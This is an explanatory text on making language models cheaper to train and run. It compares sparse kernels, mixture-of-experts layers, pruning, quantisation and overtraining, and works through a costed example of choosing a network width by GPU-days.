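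Dead units are easy to delete after training, and the smaller layer runs faster on any hardware. In a gated feed-forward block of width 2,048, each hidden unit has 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights. If 30% of 5,632 units are dead, deleting them removes about 10 million of the block's 35 million weights. But a unit that is active for one token in a hundred may still matter, so the only safe way to save computation on it is to skip it for the other 99 tokens.

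### Skipping units that are inactive for a token

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues wrote GPU programs, called sparse kernels, that do this (*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, 2026). They used ReLU and added a small penalty on the activity of hidden units. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 hidden units per layer, the recommended penalty reduced the average number of units active in each layer for a given token from 911 to 29.

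Over 30% of the units were dead at that setting, meaning they stayed inactive for a whole training batch of about a million tokens. Most of them died within the first 1,000 training steps.

When the trained model runs, the kernels work in two stages. The first computes one of each unit's two weighted sums to find which units are active, and lists them. The second reads only the weights of those units and finishes the calculation.

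The table compares sparse models with ordinary ReLU models of the same size:

| Parameters | Average accuracy, ordinary and sparse | Speed in use | Energy per token | Training speed | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4%, 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 44.6%, 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4%, 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
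| 2 billion | 49.1%, 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

The largest sparse model used more memory because Cetin and colleagues processed more examples at a time with it, which probably also helped it train faster.

Skipping more than 99% of the units makes the model only about a fifth faster. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first stage, attention and the output layer still have to run, and they contain about 58% of the weights. If skipping the rest took no time, the model would run about 1.7 times as fast. It actually ran 1.19 times as fast, probably because GPUs read scattered weights less efficiently than large blocks.

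The penalty also raised this model's loss from 2.255 to 2.297, which is roughly what we would expect from removing 30% of the parameters, based on the scaling formulas discussed earlier. A smaller ordinary model might therefore be the better choice. The one with 1 billion parameters processed 185 tokens per millisecond, compared with 141 for the sparse model with 1.5 billion. However, such formulas are only a rough guide across set-ups, and the penalty hardly affected accuracy. A fair test would compare the sparse model with a smaller ordinary one trained on the same text.

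The activation function matters too. An ordinary model with SiLU instead of ReLU scored 47.1%, compared with 46.2% for the sparse model. When Cetin and colleagues revived dead units by adding noise to their weights after every training step, the sparse model's accuracy rose to 46.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Because the model skips whole blocks, the hardware can still use fast dense multiplication for the rest.

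A layer of width 4,096 with eight experts, each with 16,384 hidden units, has about 1.7 billion parameters including attention, but a token that goes to two experts uses only about 470 million. Memory still has to hold all 1.7 billion, and if the experts are on different devices, the tokens' data have to move between devices.

In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), making mixture-of-experts models sparser lowered the best achievable loss at all five training budgets. The best models had more parameters in total but used fewer for each token. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that mixture-of-experts models can beat dense ones even with the same memory or the same total number of parameters. One likely reason is that they need less computation per token, so they can train on more text with the same total computation.

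### Training a large model, then compressing it

Another option is to train a large model, then compress it so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on 3.4 billion words of text to fill in missing words. The models had 3 to 24 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536. Larger models generally reached a given validation error sooner. Each update took longer, but they needed fewer updates and made better use of GPUs that would otherwise have spent time waiting for data from memory.

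Li and colleagues then trained models of different sizes for the same time, about 11.6 days, and compressed them by storing the weights with fewer bits, setting the smallest weights to zero, or both. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 32, for example, fits eight times as many parameters in the same memory. For most memory budgets, a large model with heavy compression was more accurate than a small one with light compression.

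Li and colleagues measured memory and the number of remaining weights but not running speed, and setting weights to zero often doesn't make a model run faster. The advantage of larger models depended on having plenty of data. With 5% of the text, the largest models no longer trained faster than medium-sized ones, and with 1% they did worse because they overfitted.

Xu and colleagues tested a similar approach on a more recent architecture. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its parameters and trained what was left on another 50 billion. They also trained the smaller models from random weights, on either 50 billion or 250 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests:

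| What they removed | Large model, then pruned | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Width | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Pruning a larger model gave much better results than training a small one from scratch when both small models trained on 50 billion tokens. When the model trained from scratch could use as many tokens as the whole pruning process, it did better than models made by removing layers or width with the methods in the table. Two other ways of removing larger parts still beat training from scratch, by 0.6 and 1.4 points.

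The large model needs more computation than a small one to train on the same number of tokens. By the 6ND estimate, training and pruning the large model took about 1.1 × 10²² operations. Training a 4.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes about 6.8 × 10²¹, or 38% less. Starting small was therefore usually the more efficient way to produce a single small model that has to run fast on ordinary hardware.

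If the large model already exists, developers only need to retrain the pruned model, which takes a fifth as much computation as training from scratch on 250 billion tokens. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, pruned from one with 31 billion, that beat the developers' other 8-billion-parameter versions and needed much less training computation, not counting the original model's. Developers who want several sizes can spread the computation used to train the large model across all of them.

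### Training a smaller model for longer

The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds that cost and concludes that developers who expect about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the rule would give.

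We can see why by using the constants from the original Chinchilla fit. These two models would have the same predicted loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 350 billion | 1.05 × 10²² | 10 billion |
| 2.5 billion | 875 billion | 1.31 × 10²² | 5 billion |

The smaller model needs two and a half times as much text and 25% more compute to train, but half as much compute to run, so it uses less compute overall after processing about 525 billion tokens. Sardana and colleagues found that models kept improving when trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the gains at such high ones. The smaller model may therefore have to process more than 525 billion tokens before it saves compute overall.

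Developers already train small models on large amounts of data for their size. Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 8 trillion tokens, or about 890 per parameter (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*).

Roberts and colleagues studied models that can try a problem several times. With a fixed amount of compute for answering, a smaller model gets more tries. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they compared models trained with equal compute. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on far more text, could make about 27 tries with the compute that a model with 455 million needed for about two. At least one of the smaller model's answers was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the larger model.

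The small, long-trained models did better on all eight tasks, but every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any of a model's answers is right, so it is most relevant when answers are easy to check, for example by running tests on code. If a user sees only one answer, the larger model's better first attempt may matter more.

### Choosing between three widths

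Li and colleagues provide a realistic case for choosing a size. They trained three 12-layer models on the same text, stopped them at similar validation perplexity, and trained each a little further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The wider models had trained for less time. Test errors were close:

| Width | Weights in the layers | Test error | Operations per sentence pair (128 tokens) |
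|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 85 million | 15.7% | 22 billion |
| 1,024 | 151 million | 14.5% | 39 billion |
| 1,536 | 340 million | 14.9% | 87 billion |

The weights and operations are estimates from the models' dimensions. To compare total GPU time, suppose that training took 12, 10 and 8 GPU-days, from the narrowest model to the widest. These times are invented, but they match the order that Li and colleagues found. Suppose also that a GPU performs 50 trillion operations per second in use. Processing a billion sentence pairs would then take 5.0, 8.9 and 20.1 GPU-days.

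| Sentence pairs processed | Total for width 768 | Total for width 1,024 | Total for width 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 12.5 GPU-days | 10.9 | **10.0** |
| 300 million | 13.5 | **12.7** | 14.0 |
| 1 billion | **17.0** | 18.9 | 28.1 |

The widest model is cheapest for up to about 180 million pairs, the middle one from there to about 510 million, and the narrowest beyond that. The wider models have slightly lower test error than the narrowest, so overfitting is not a reason to choose the narrowest.

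Training all three models to find the best width takes 30 GPU-days, far more than the right choice saves at 100 million pairs. For a lightly used network, picking a width that is probably more than enough and training only once can use less compute overall.

### When is the larger network worth paying for?

Even a small difference in test error can justify a larger network. On a billion pairs, the middle model uses 1.9 more GPU-days than the narrowest but makes about 12 million fewer mistakes, if the measured gap of 1.2 percentage points is real. That would be worth the extra compute in almost any application. Repeating the training from several random starts, to check whether the errors really are equal, is therefore worthwhile before choosing a model based on compute.

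Cost is the main reason to choose the smaller network when all of these hold:

- Its test error matches the larger one's in repeated runs, with regularisation tuned separately for each size.
- People will use it heavily, or it has to answer quickly or fit on a small device.
- Training reaches a good solution reliably at that size.

If the larger network still has higher test error after tuning, overfitting may be another reason to avoid it, though poor training settings can also raise test error.

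A larger network is worth using when adding units still reduces errors that matter, or when smaller networks often get stuck in training. It can also make sense if the network will rarely be run, or if it will be used to produce several smaller models.

For very small networks, the choice of size may hardly matter. In Matveev and colleagues' MNIST experiment, widening both hidden layers from 64 to 160 units barely improved accuracy but nearly tripled the number of weights, from about 55,000 to 153,000. But the larger network still needs only about 300,000 operations per image, too few to fully use a modern GPU, so the two would probably run at almost the same speed.
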